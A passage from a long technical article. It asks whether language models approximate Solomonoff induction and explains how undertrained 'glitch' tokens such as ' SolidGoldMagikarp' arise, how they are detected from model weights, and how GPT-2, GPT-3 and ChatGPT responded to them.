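The fraction is the same for every next token $a$, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The approximation on the right holds almost by construction, because Wan and Mei built $\overline{M}$ from the model's own probabilities. It would hold just as well for an untrained network that gave every token the same probability. The main claim is the approximation on the left, that $\overline{M}$ is close to $M$, and Wan and Mei assume it. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's work states this assumption openly.

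Wan and Mei also suggest, by analogy, that larger models perform better because they approximate Solomonoff's prior more closely, and that models learn from examples in a prompt because Solomonoff's predictor converges to the truth. They do not show that the convergence guarantee still holds under the approximation, and they concede that the complexity of real text distributions is hard to measure.

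They did derive a practical prediction, that the examples a model finds hard should be the most useful in a prompt. Across four models and three text-classification tasks, hard examples beat easy ones in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. They did not compare either set with randomly chosen examples. Even without Solomonoff's theory, one might expect hard examples to be more informative.

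### Evidence from trained networks

Zenil and colleagues argue that the training loss does not favor short programs. It is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its training text. If a developer doubles the share of computer code in the data, the best predictor changes to match, regardless of which documents are simpler. They accept that a network could learn to weight explanations by length, but argue that a low loss is not evidence that it has.

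Genewein and colleagues describe experiments that trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs, with limits on program length and running time. As these limits rise, the distribution of the output approaches Solomonoff's prior, so a network that predicted it perfectly would approach Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues regard diverse human text as a "highly biased but approximately universal" substitute for this output. Their position is therefore partly a claim about what people write, and it relies mostly on the prior learned from human text.

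Their main evidence from large models is that language models can compress kinds of data they were not trained to predict. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter text model, compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the files it compressed, but they show that a model trained on text can find regularities in unfamiliar data. However, a model could compress well without giving more weight to explanations with shorter programs. Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such successes come from broad training data or from the network's inductive bias.

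Zenil and colleagues tested 26 open models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gave this code a weight of 10% would never need more than 3.32 bits beyond what the code needs, by the same bound that applies to Solomonoff's prior. On each model's worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model needed 4.5 more bits than the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

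These gaps are less damaging than they look, because a Solomonoff predictor need not give the simple code as much as 10%. If a program for the code takes 100 bits, the predictor could trail the code by 100 bits without violating its guarantee. A gap that never stops growing would be stronger evidence. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for three models and kept growing for three others. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their measurements. They discarded any probability that a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, up to 83% for one model, and some results changed when they put spaces between the digits.

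A one-week project posted on the forum LessWrong, *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff*, gave GPT-2 models 10,000 strings of 0s and 1s produced by random programs. The models predicted these strings nearly as well as a transformer trained on such output, and much better than statistical models that use only the last few symbols. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The result fits the view that in-context learning approximates Solomonoff induction. But random programs mostly produce simple strings, so a model that had only learned from human text to continue repeated patterns might also do well. The post does not settle which explanation is right.

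Even when a predictor does search through explicit rules, preferring short ones may not help. In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues showed several predictors the first 16 bits of 48 ambiguous sequences and scored them on the next 64 bits. When every rule that fitted the opening got equal weight, 74.8% of predictions were correct, compared with 65.4% when shorter rules got more weight.

### Copying a symbol that never appeared

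A made-up example shows how a simplicity prior treats missing data. A learner knows there are 50,000 symbols and reads a long series of quoted symbols, each followed by a copy. By the end, it has seen 49,900 of them quoted and copied, and has never seen the other 100. Someone then quotes one of those 100.

"Copy whatever is quoted" fits all the data. So does "copy whatever is quoted, except for these 100 symbols". But the second rule has to list its exceptions, and there are so many ways to choose 100 symbols out of 50,000 that identifying one choice takes

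$$\log_2 \binom{50{,}000}{100} \approx 1{,}036 \text{ bits}$$

The odds in favour of the general rule are therefore $2^{1036}$ to 1, or about $10^{312}$ to 1. Both rules predicted every copy correctly, so the data do not change the odds. A rule that makes an exception only for the symbol now being quoted is a stronger alternative, because naming one symbol takes only 15.6 bits. The odds still favour the general rule by about 50,000 to 1, so the learner should copy the new symbol.

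A short rule, "copy unless the symbol has never occurred before", also covers all 100 symbols without listing them. The extra condition might add 30 bits, about as many as it takes to name two symbols. The odds against this rule would then be only about a billion to 1, and a different choice of machine could reverse them, because the gap is just tens of bits.

Unlike the list of exceptions, this short rule has already failed on the data. The first time each of the learner's 49,900 symbols was quoted, the rule predicted that no copy would follow, but one did. A single such case refutes a strict version of the rule. A softer version might give a new symbol a 50% chance of being copied, but it would lose one bit to the general rule at each first occurrence, or 49,900 bits in total. Even if some other machine gave it a 30-bit head start, 30 first occurrences would cancel that.

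Ordinary text provides equivalent evidence about copying when a rare name appears for the first time in the training set and then again a few lines later. A name that appears only once provides no such evidence.

One version of the rule is "after the millionth quotation, stop copying new symbols". If the data end before the millionth quotation, no first occurrence can count against this version. Specifying the millionth quotation takes about 20 more bits, so a simplicity prior gives odds of roughly $10^{15}$ to 1 against it. Data about earlier quotations can't rule out such rules, however improbable the prior makes them.

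The learner can still learn something from never seeing the 100 symbols. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) describes an ideal learner of grammar that adopts a restriction once it saves more bits in describing what the learner has heard than it takes to state. If all the symbols would normally be quoted equally often, a rule that the 100 symbols never appear saves 0.0029 bits on each quotation. After about 359,000 quotations, the total saving exceeds the 1,036 bits needed to list the symbols. At that point the learner should be surprised to see one of them. But the restriction only concerns which symbols people quote, so once the symbol has appeared, the learner should still copy it.

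This learner can tell all 50,000 symbols apart from the start. A language model has to learn an input and an output vector for each token. Each token is new only the first time it appears in training, and after that its vectors begin to change. A network might therefore fail to copy an unseen token even if it had learned the general rule perfectly.

### Predictions for strange inputs

The table compares what each prior implies when a base model receives a quoted token that never occurred in training, a word repeated hundreds of times, or gibberish.

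| Input | Inductive bias | Human-text prior | Solomonoff's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen token, quoted for copying | An arbitrary or default answer, depending on the starting weights and training procedure | No defined prediction; a copy if the network represents the token much like familiar ones | A copy |
| Long repetition | Depends on the architecture, for instance how it encodes positions | More of the same, until people would usually stop | More of the same, with growing confidence |
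| Gibberish | A default prediction, or an arbitrary one | Whatever tends to follow such strings in documents | More gibberish, spread almost evenly over the symbols |

As a repetition gets longer, Solomonoff's predictor becomes more confident that it will continue, because a program that stops at a particular point needs extra bits to specify where. Human writers stop for reasons that have little to do with program length, such as the end of a song. Pretraining on human text therefore gives a model evidence that a repetition will end, but little evidence about when, because very long runs are rare in that text.

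Random gibberish has no short description, so every program that prints it must either contain the string in some form or produce random symbols. Programs that produce random symbols keep producing them, and a program that switches to English must specify both when to switch and what English to print. A model with a prior learned from human text might treat the string as a password, a corrupted file or stray characters at the top of a web page, after which ordinary sentences are quite likely. So when a base model continues random tokens with fluent English, its behavior fits a prior learned from human text better than Solomonoff's simplicity prior.

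## How undertrained tokens arise and what training does to them

The learner in the copying example never saw 100 of its 50,000 symbols. Real vocabularies contain such symbols too. Land and Bartolo examined 24 open models and found severely undertrained tokens in all of them, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the systems that still have glitch tokens.

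### Where the tokens come from

Members of the Reddit forum r/counting post ever-larger whole numbers. The most prolific, ranked in a chart called the Hall of Counters, include SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks and davidjl123. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for each of these names, with the last cut short to " davidjl". A member's name appears next to every post, so an unfiltered copy of the forum would contain it often enough for byte-pair encoding to merge it into a single token. Pages of bare numbers make poor training text, and OpenAI may well have left them out when it trained the model itself.

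This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the text used to build GPT-2's tokenizer. It has some support: many of the 141 glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins listed never occur in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). Other strings on the list come from the log files of games such as Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, from the page code of an online shop, and from a Japanese mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons.

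A single file can be enough to create a token, because byte-pair encoding counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents it occurs in. The text used to train the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, is public, and Land and Bartolo traced several undertrained tokens to individual documents in it. One document illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating filler Latin. Another listed the solutions of a Wordle game by dialect, which put "Ostschwizertütsch" into the vocabulary.

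Merging also leaves fragments behind, like "es" in the toy example. GPT-2's merged tokens are numbered in the order they were merged, and " TheNitrome" is number 42,089, immediately before " TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name occurs, so the model sees the fragment only where "Fan" doesn't follow. Similarly, " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, so " practition" appears just 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneer".

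Developers cannot simply delete the fragments, because the tokenizer builds normal tokens from some of them. Tang and colleagues removed the merge rule behind every glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, one of Alibaba's open models. This repaired 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so without that merge the word split into three pieces and the model failed on it.

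Some tokens can never occur in valid text. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses 13 of the 256 possible bytes, but GPT-2's vocabulary includes a token for each of the 256. GPT-2's training text also seems to have contained no tabs or carriage returns, probably because they were removed when the text was prepared. Developers also add tokens by hand, including numbered spares for later finetuning, and sometimes make mistakes. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 emoji tokens that their tokenizer never produces.

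### The output vector of a token that is never correct

Let $u_i$ be the output vector of token $i$, so that its score is $s_i = u_i \cdot h$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if token $i$ comes next in the training text and 0 if it does not. If the token that does come next is $t$, the cross-entropy loss at that position is

$$\mathcal{L} = -s_t + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Raising $s_i$ by a small amount raises the second term by $p_i$ times that amount, and it lowers the first term by the full amount if $i = t$. The loss therefore changes at the rate $p_i - y_i$. Because $s_i$ is the product of $u_i$ and $h$, the gradient for the whole vector, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

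$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

Training steps in the opposite direction. With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the step, plain gradient descent gives

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h$$

The vector of the correct token moves towards $h$, and the vectors of all other tokens move away from $h$. In the cat example, where $h$ was (2, 1), suppose " mat" comes next and the learning rate is 0.1. One update raises the score of " mat" after the same text from 2 to 2.15, and lowers " floor" from 1 to 0.87 and " moon" from −1 to −1.02.

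For a token that never occurs, $y_i$ is 0 at every position, so every position in the training text pushes its output vector away from the current $h$. The push is proportional to $p_i$, the probability that the model wrongly gave the token, so it weakens as it succeeds. If the same $h$ came up again and again and the other scores stayed put, the probability after $n$ steps would follow

$$\frac{1}{p_i(n)} \approx \frac{1}{p_i(0)} + \eta\,\lVert h \rVert^2\, n$$

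With the numbers from the cat example, $\eta\lVert h \rVert^2$ is 0.5. A token that started with a probability of one in 50,000 would fall to about one in 550,000 after a million steps, and its probability would keep falling without ever reaching zero.

Most developers train large models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients for the same weight. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) found that, in the table of token vectors, the average squared gradient was roughly proportional to a token's frequency. Adam divides by the square root of that average, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another has its gradients scaled up about 100 times as much. The push on rare tokens is therefore stronger than the formula suggests.

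Adam also makes the whole table of output vectors drift. In plain gradient descent, the changes at each position cancel, as the three changes in the cat example do, so the average output vector stays where it started. Under Adam they no longer cancel. In the small GPT-2-style models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained, the average vector ended up 63% to 82% as long as a typical vector. When they changed Adam to rescale all tokens equally, the figure was 1% to 3%.

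Tokens that occur a few times also get an occasional pull. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, separated the forces on the rarest fifth of the vocabulary in a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. Positions where a rare token is correct pull its vector towards $h$, and positions where another token is correct, rare or common, push it away. They kept the pull and selectively switched off the pushes from rare and common tokens. With the push from common tokens active, the model's perplexity on rare tokens was 645, almost ten times as high as without it. The push that training applies to absent tokens therefore also damages tokens that do occur, if they are rare enough.

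Tokens that a model often reads but never has to predict provide an indirect check on the derivation. One example is the start-of-text marker in Jamba, a model from AI21. The marker's vectors show clear signs of training, yet the highest probability Jamba gave it across the prompts that Land and Bartolo tried was about one in 100 million. They note that Jamba's probabilities are unusually sharp in general, perhaps because of its architecture, so the exact figure may be peculiar to that model.

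Training does teach a model not to produce a token that never occurs, because some other token is the right answer at every training position. The ideal learner in the copying example could come to expect that nobody would quote a missing symbol and still copy it if somebody did. But a language model has one output vector per token, and training adjusts the missing token's vector to make it less likely after every kind of text, including text that calls for copying. No training example teaches the network to make an exception when it should copy this token.

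Land and Bartolo suggest that models learn to give absent tokens low scores as a group. Training updates the output vectors of all these tokens in much the same way, so the vectors should end up pointing in a similar direction. A model could then keep a constant component in $h$ that gives them all very low scores. They present this as a working hypothesis, but their method of finding such tokens depends on it and works.

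### Vectors that can never win

A token's output vector can also lie where no text could make that token the model's top choice. Suppose the cat example had a fourth token with the output vector (0, 2/3), the average of the other three. For any $h$, its score is the average of their scores, so it never exceeds the highest of them. The model could never write this token at temperature 0, and the token's probability could never exceed one quarter.

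The same argument covers any vector inside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest convex shape containing them. Every point inside is a weighted average of the corners, so for every $h$ at least one corner scores higher. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this in *Stolen Probability* and looked for the effect in small recurrent models. In one model with vectors of 100 numbers, the 500 words inside the hull with the highest peak probabilities on the training text peaked at 8.6% on average, compared with 92.9% for the top 500 words outside it. With 200 numbers per vector, the gap narrowed to 40.0% against 97.3%. Their method of deciding which words lay inside was approximate.

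A token can never be a model's top prediction if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors. Glitch tokens aren't necessarily inside the hull, even though Rumbelow and Watkins found theirs among the tokens closest to the average of all the vectors. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, even a point close to the average can be a corner of the hull. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test for tokens that can never be the top prediction and found none in seven language models, including GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, mostly rare fragments and noise.

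For the language models, the search started from an $h$ that points the same way as the token's own output vector, and it needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. So some value of $h$ would make GPT-2 write " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the geometry of its output table does not explain why a token fails. The layers may still never produce that $h$. Grivas and colleagues suspect that some tokens are reachable in principle but very hard to reach through training.

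### The input vector of a token that never occurs

If a model has separate tables, the loss never corrects an absent token's row in the input table, just as it never corrects the weight on a pixel that is always black. Only weight decay, the penalty that pushes weights towards zero, can still change it. At each step, decay multiplies every number in the row by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, what remains of the starting vector is

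$$(1 - 0.0003 \times 0.1)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5% of its original length. The length halves roughly every 23,000 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and if it averaged half of this value, 22% would remain.

Some models do not shrink their unused rows. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to weights used in the current step, and that the first version of OLMo applied none to its token vectors, so unused rows in these models stay near their random starting values. A row that does shrink keeps its original direction, and because many models rescale the signal before each layer, the first layer may still receive that arbitrary direction at full strength. Whether or not the row shrinks, it contains no information about the token's meaning or spelling.

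In a tied model, the shared vector of a token absent from the training data still changes, because the output side pushes it down. Other absent tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so when one of them appears in a prompt, the layers may not distinguish it well from the rest.

### Finding undertrained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo use the traces of these effects to find undertrained tokens without seeing the training text. In models with separate input and output tables, they suspect the tokens with the shortest input vectors. In tied models, they average the output vectors of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as the numbered spares, and rank all other tokens by how closely their vectors match the direction of this average.

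A suspicious vector does not prove that the model mishandles the token, so they test the top 2% of the ranking with three prompts designed to make any normal token very likely. One shows a device that echoes its input, with the token already echoed many times. Another has an assistant explain what the token means, and the third repeats the token over and over. If the token's probability stays below 1% on all three prompts, they count it as confirmed as undertrained.

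Few developers publish the token frequencies needed to check this ranking, but the Allen Institute for AI supplied the counts for its OLMo models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7, all the indicators closely tracked how often a token had occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common, over ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo then ran the prompts on the whole vocabulary instead of only the top 2%. They confirmed 191 of the 49,575 tokens (0.4%) as undertrained. The top 2% had contained 175 of these, so the indicator missed few of the worst cases.

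The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the test. Tang and colleagues asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. By that standard, 17% of the tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 0.4% of a vocabulary of the same size. A model can miscount the letters of a word that appears thousands of times in its training data, so the 17% figure is weak evidence of how rare those tokens were in training.

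### The same tokenizer with different training text

Several of the models that Land and Bartolo tested share a tokenizer but were trained on different text, so they form a natural experiment. Each had about 1,000 candidate tokens.

| Model | Tokenizer | Model's training text | Confirmed undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's | OpenAI's web text | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | OpenAI's web text | 67 of 999 |
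| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | Other text | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | The Pile | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Learned from the Pile | The Pile | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | Learned from the Pile | The Pile | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Learned from the Pile | Other text | 178 of 993 |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were trained on the same collection of text, but GPT-J inherited its vocabulary from GPT-2 and has 20 times as many confirmed undertrained tokens. OLMo took over GPT-NeoX's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and its count is nearly 18 times as high as GPT-NeoX's. These differences depend on whether the vocabulary matches the training text, not on either one alone. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in either GPT-2 model, so the name may have appeared often enough in GPT-2's training text for GPT-2 to be able to produce it.

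Other differences between the models complicate the comparison. They differ in size and in how they apply weight decay, and because the GPT-2 models have tied tables, their candidates were chosen with the other indicator. Model size or length of training can also affect the number of undertrained tokens. Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters have the same vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 undertrained tokens in the smaller one and 800 in the larger. Still, such differences can't easily explain a count of 10 in one model and 178 in another when both have the same vocabulary and untied tables.

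### The vectors of gpt-oss and what GPT-5 had read

Land and Bartolo could prompt closed models but not inspect their weights. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens that were undertrained in open models with the same tokenizer. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which use the same tokenizer as GPT-4o and GPT-5. Anyone could then find tokens with suspicious vectors in gpt-oss and try them on GPT-5.

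About 936 of the roughly 200,000 tokens in gpt-oss have vectors with lengths of only around 2. Nearly all of them are reserved tokens or unused bytes, as expected from decay. The longest vectors, at more than 240, belong to ordinary English tokens such as " accordingly" and " code". But junk tokens, including pieces of Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from lottery and adult websites, also have long vectors, of about 195 to 214. If these tokens had never occurred in training, decay should have shrunk their vectors like those of the unused bytes.

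When a user asked GPT-5 to repeat one of the Abkhaz words, "ауааԥсыра" ("population"), it replied with the Malayalam word for "people". The reply partly preserved the meaning. This might happen if a few occurrences in training taught the model what the word meant when reading it, while nearly every training position made the model less likely to predict it. A single reply is weak evidence for this explanation.

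A larger test used 49 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors. The tester asked each model four times to translate the token and name its language. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 tokens and wrong every time for 19. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the phrases are not hard in themselves. The OpenAI models also tended to do better on phrases that appear more often on GitHub, a website for sharing code (the rank correlation was 0.448). Some projects there contain spam or lists of phrases for moderators to block. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-5 had read some of the phrases there, though the phrases found more often on GitHub may simply be more common everywhere.

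Critics objected that a vector's length depends on many things, and that only experiments that intervene on the model could separate them. They also pointed out that the decay argument holds only if the input and output tables are separate and the decay applies directly to the weights. These objections are fair, and the meaning of a long vector is particularly unclear. In GPT-2, whose tables are tied, *Measuring Affinity* found that many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. By contrast, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes clusters of unwanted words in the output table of a small Qwen model to those words being too common in its training text. Adam's enlarged updates could also lengthen the vector of a token that occurred only a handful of times. The translation test is better evidence, because a model that can translate a token must have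 learned something about it. A wrong translation is harder to interpret, since a token may have occurred in training without the model learning its meaning.

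## What models do when given undertrained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens in January 2023 while looking for an automatic way to find the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen word. Their method adjusted input vectors step by step and had to keep them close to the vectors of real tokens, so they studied how those vectors are arranged. They sorted the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each one. Most clusters had a clear theme, but the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", were nearest to the centres of many unrelated clusters. The vectors of these strings were close to the average of all the token vectors. A web search revealed little about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave a bewildering answer.

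### The replies recorded in 2023

ChatGPT offered no control over temperature and changed from day to day, so Rumbelow and Watkins switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and set the temperature to 0. They asked it to repeat each token in the vocabulary. The model repeated the great majority, sometimes in capitals or with hyphens between the letters. Rumbelow and Watkins then gave the few thousand failures to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which cut the number to 374.

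They called 241 of these "merely confused". ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", so it had evidently learned which words the fragments come from, and other prompts could get it to produce the fragment alone. The remaining 133 tokens, a list that later grew to 141, led to much stranger replies.

| Kind of reply | Token | Reply | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "distribute" | ChatGPT |
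| Another word | " TheNitromeFan" | "182" | ChatGPT |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Evasion | Many | "I can't hear you", "I can't do that" | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Unrelated spelling | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Invented pronunciation | "oreAndOnline" | "It's pronounced 'noun'" | davinci-instruct-beta |

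For a few tokens, ChatGPT returned the same wrong word over many attempts. For most of the others, it stopped after the opening quotation mark. For some long tokens that contain shorter glitch tokens, it wrote the beginning and stopped where the first shorter one would have started.

The catalogue shows the range of replies but not how often each kind occurs, because the examples come from several prompt phrasings and repeated attempts. The only frequency on record is for " newcom", an ordinary fragment of "newcomer" that the models can repeat easily. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that it appeared in about 15% of many thousands of replies from davinci-instruct-beta, whichever glitch token they had asked about. GPT-2 and GPT-J never did this.

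The replies sometimes varied even at temperature 0. Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta answered "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins suspect rounding errors, which differ slightly from run to run and can change the model's top choice only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Such near-ties would mean that the model had no strong prediction.

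GPT-2 and GPT-J are base models, so asking them to repeat a string is a poor test. They mostly responded with bland, repetitive apologies, although GPT-2 XL occasionally wrote that it was the most powerful being in the world. For a fairer test, Rumbelow and Watkins showed each model three strings, each followed by its copy, and then a new string.

| Model | Glitch tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
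|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings were random letters and digits, which these models had almost certainly never read. The tokenizer splits such strings into short, common pieces, and GPT-J copied all 100 strings. So the models had learned to copy unfamiliar text, and they fail when one undertrained token stands for the whole string. GPT-2 XL copied half of the glitch tokens, which fits the evidence that OpenAI's training text for GPT-2 contained some of these names and GPT-J's did not.

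### Fingerprints of the base model

OpenAI's GPT-3 family included four early base models of increasing size, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and a later one, code-davinci-002. OpenAI also sold instruction-trained versions, and it was not always clear which base model each came from. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (janus and JDP, 2023) matched them by their replies to " SolidGoldMagikarp". For each instruction-trained model, janus and JDP found a token that it strongly favoured when asked to repeat the string, then looked up the probability that each base model gave to that token.

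| Model | Type | "dis", as in "disperse" | "dist", as in "distribute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction-trained | 99.99% | 0.0000004% |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-trained | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| davinci | Base | 0.037% | 0.003% |
| curie | Base | 0.003% | 0.005% |
| babbage | Base | 0.018% | 0.003% |
| ada | Base | 0.011% | 0.057% |

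Code-davinci-002, the base model of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, split most of its probability almost evenly between the two words, and each descendant put nearly all of its probability on one of them. The other base models gave either word less than 0.1%. The peculiar answer therefore came from pretraining, and instruction training turned a rough preference into near certainty. The tiny probability of "dist" in text-davinci-002 probably has no special meaning, because janus and JDP note that this model gives almost nothing to any token except its first choice.

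Among the smaller models, the match was clear for curie, which gave its descendant's favoured token a probability of 2.8%, while every other base model gave it less than 0.01%. The match was weak for ada, which gave its descendant's favoured token 0.30%, compared with 0.20% from davinci. Two instruction-trained models, text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, matched none of the five base models. Either their base model was not among the five or their later training had changed the reply.

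The reply is stable mostly because finetuning barely changes the token's input vector. A token that hardly occurred in pretraining is unlikely to occur much in the finetuning examples either. Finetuning does change the layers, but apparently too little to break the link between that vector and "distribute". As long as OpenAI kept the same base model and vocabulary, the reply could persist through several products.

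Janus and JDP hoped to show the stronger result that any two models with the same starting weights would give the same odd replies. They guessed that an untrained vector keeps its random starting value, which may by chance lie near the vectors of real concepts. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the base models and their descendants also share all the results of pretraining. A better test would train two models from the same starting weights on different text.

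Some of ChatGPT's replies changed within a few weeks. Its answer for " Smartstocks" went from "Followers" to "406" and then to no reply. On 14 February 2023 ChatGPT stopped having trouble with these tokens. Watkins at first thought this was a deliberate fix, but he came to doubt it in *' petertodd''s last stand* (Watkins, 2024). A change of tokenizer could have had the same effect, because GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI offered developers soon afterwards, uses a newer one that splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into familiar pieces.

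### The " petertodd" token

Watkins spent longest on " petertodd", the online name of a software developer known for his work on Bitcoin. He keeps the space and the quotation marks to show that he means the token, not the man. When asked to repeat it, davinci-instruct-beta spelled out phrases such as "N-U-T-S-A-N-D-B-A-L-L-S" and, once, a complaint that nothing is fair in this world of madness. When asked for stories, poems or associations, GPT-3 models produced text about entropy, destruction and domination. They also often replaced " petertodd" with " Leilan", another glitch token, from the game Puzzle & Dragons, and wrote about a goddess.

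*The ' petertodd' phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) presents these outputs with little analysis, and they are hard to weigh as evidence. A request for a poem about any unknown name invites grand themes. To attribute the themes to the token, one would want to run the same prompts with many other rare names and have someone who had not chosen the examples count how often the themes appear. GPT-J, which has the same token, doesn't seem to share the dark associations, so they must depend on something in GPT-3's training. The cause could be the training text, since a colleague of Watkins concluded that GPT-3 had been trained on the developer's website and recalled it inconsistently. It could also be an accident of where the token's vector ended up. Watkins and some of his readers took replies like these as a glimpse of something alien in the models, but that reading needs much more evidence than this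 case.

### Definitions of points that belong to no token

GPT-J can take any list of 4,096 numbers as an input vector, whether or not it belongs to a token. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins (2023) used this to study the regions between tokens. He picked points at fixed distances from the average token vector and put each one where a word would normally go in the prompt "A typical definition of ... is". According to the later *Mapping the semantic void III*, he sampled 100 random points at each distance and sorted GPT-J's definitions by theme.

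The definitions were fluent and kept returning to a few topics, including holes, small flat yellowish-white things, and people who are not members of the British royal family. The topics depended on the distance from the average. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (Watkins, 2024) reports many of the same definitions from fifteen other open base models in four families.

The prompt explains part of this. GPT-J completes "A typical definition of" followed by empty quotation marks with "A person who is a member of a group", without any artificial vector. When the word to define carries no information, the model still has to write something that reads like a definition, and a vague one fits best. This is a default prediction in the earlier sense, but it follows from the prompt rather than from the frequency of tokens in general. The prompt also helps explain why model families agree, because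 they all learned what definitions look like from similar text. It does not explain why the topics are so specific.

A point's distance from the average token vector could matter partly because GPT-J's first layer rescales its input to a standard size, and so responds mainly to the input's direction. Each point is $v = c + r\,d$, where $c$ is the average token vector, $r$ the distance and $d$ a random unit vector. When $r$ is small compared with the length of $c$, $v$ points in almost the same direction as $c$, so the rescaled input is nearly the same for all such points. When $r$ is large, $v$ points in almost the same direction as $d$, which resembles no token.

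The same reasoning applies to real glitch tokens. In GPT-J, tokens are on average 1.00 from $c$, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 away and several others are equally close. Asking GPT-J to repeat one of these tokens is therefore much like asking it to define a point near the middle of the void.

### Random vectors or nearby meanings

These observations have led to two explanations of the strange replies. One is that the token's vector is close to random or close to the average, and the layers process it like any other vector, so the output is an accident or a default. The other is that the vector lies near the vector of a real concept, either by chance or because a few occurrences in training moved it there, and the network responds to that concept.

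Consider the geometry in GPT-J. If two tokens lie at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from the average in unrelated directions, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2}$$

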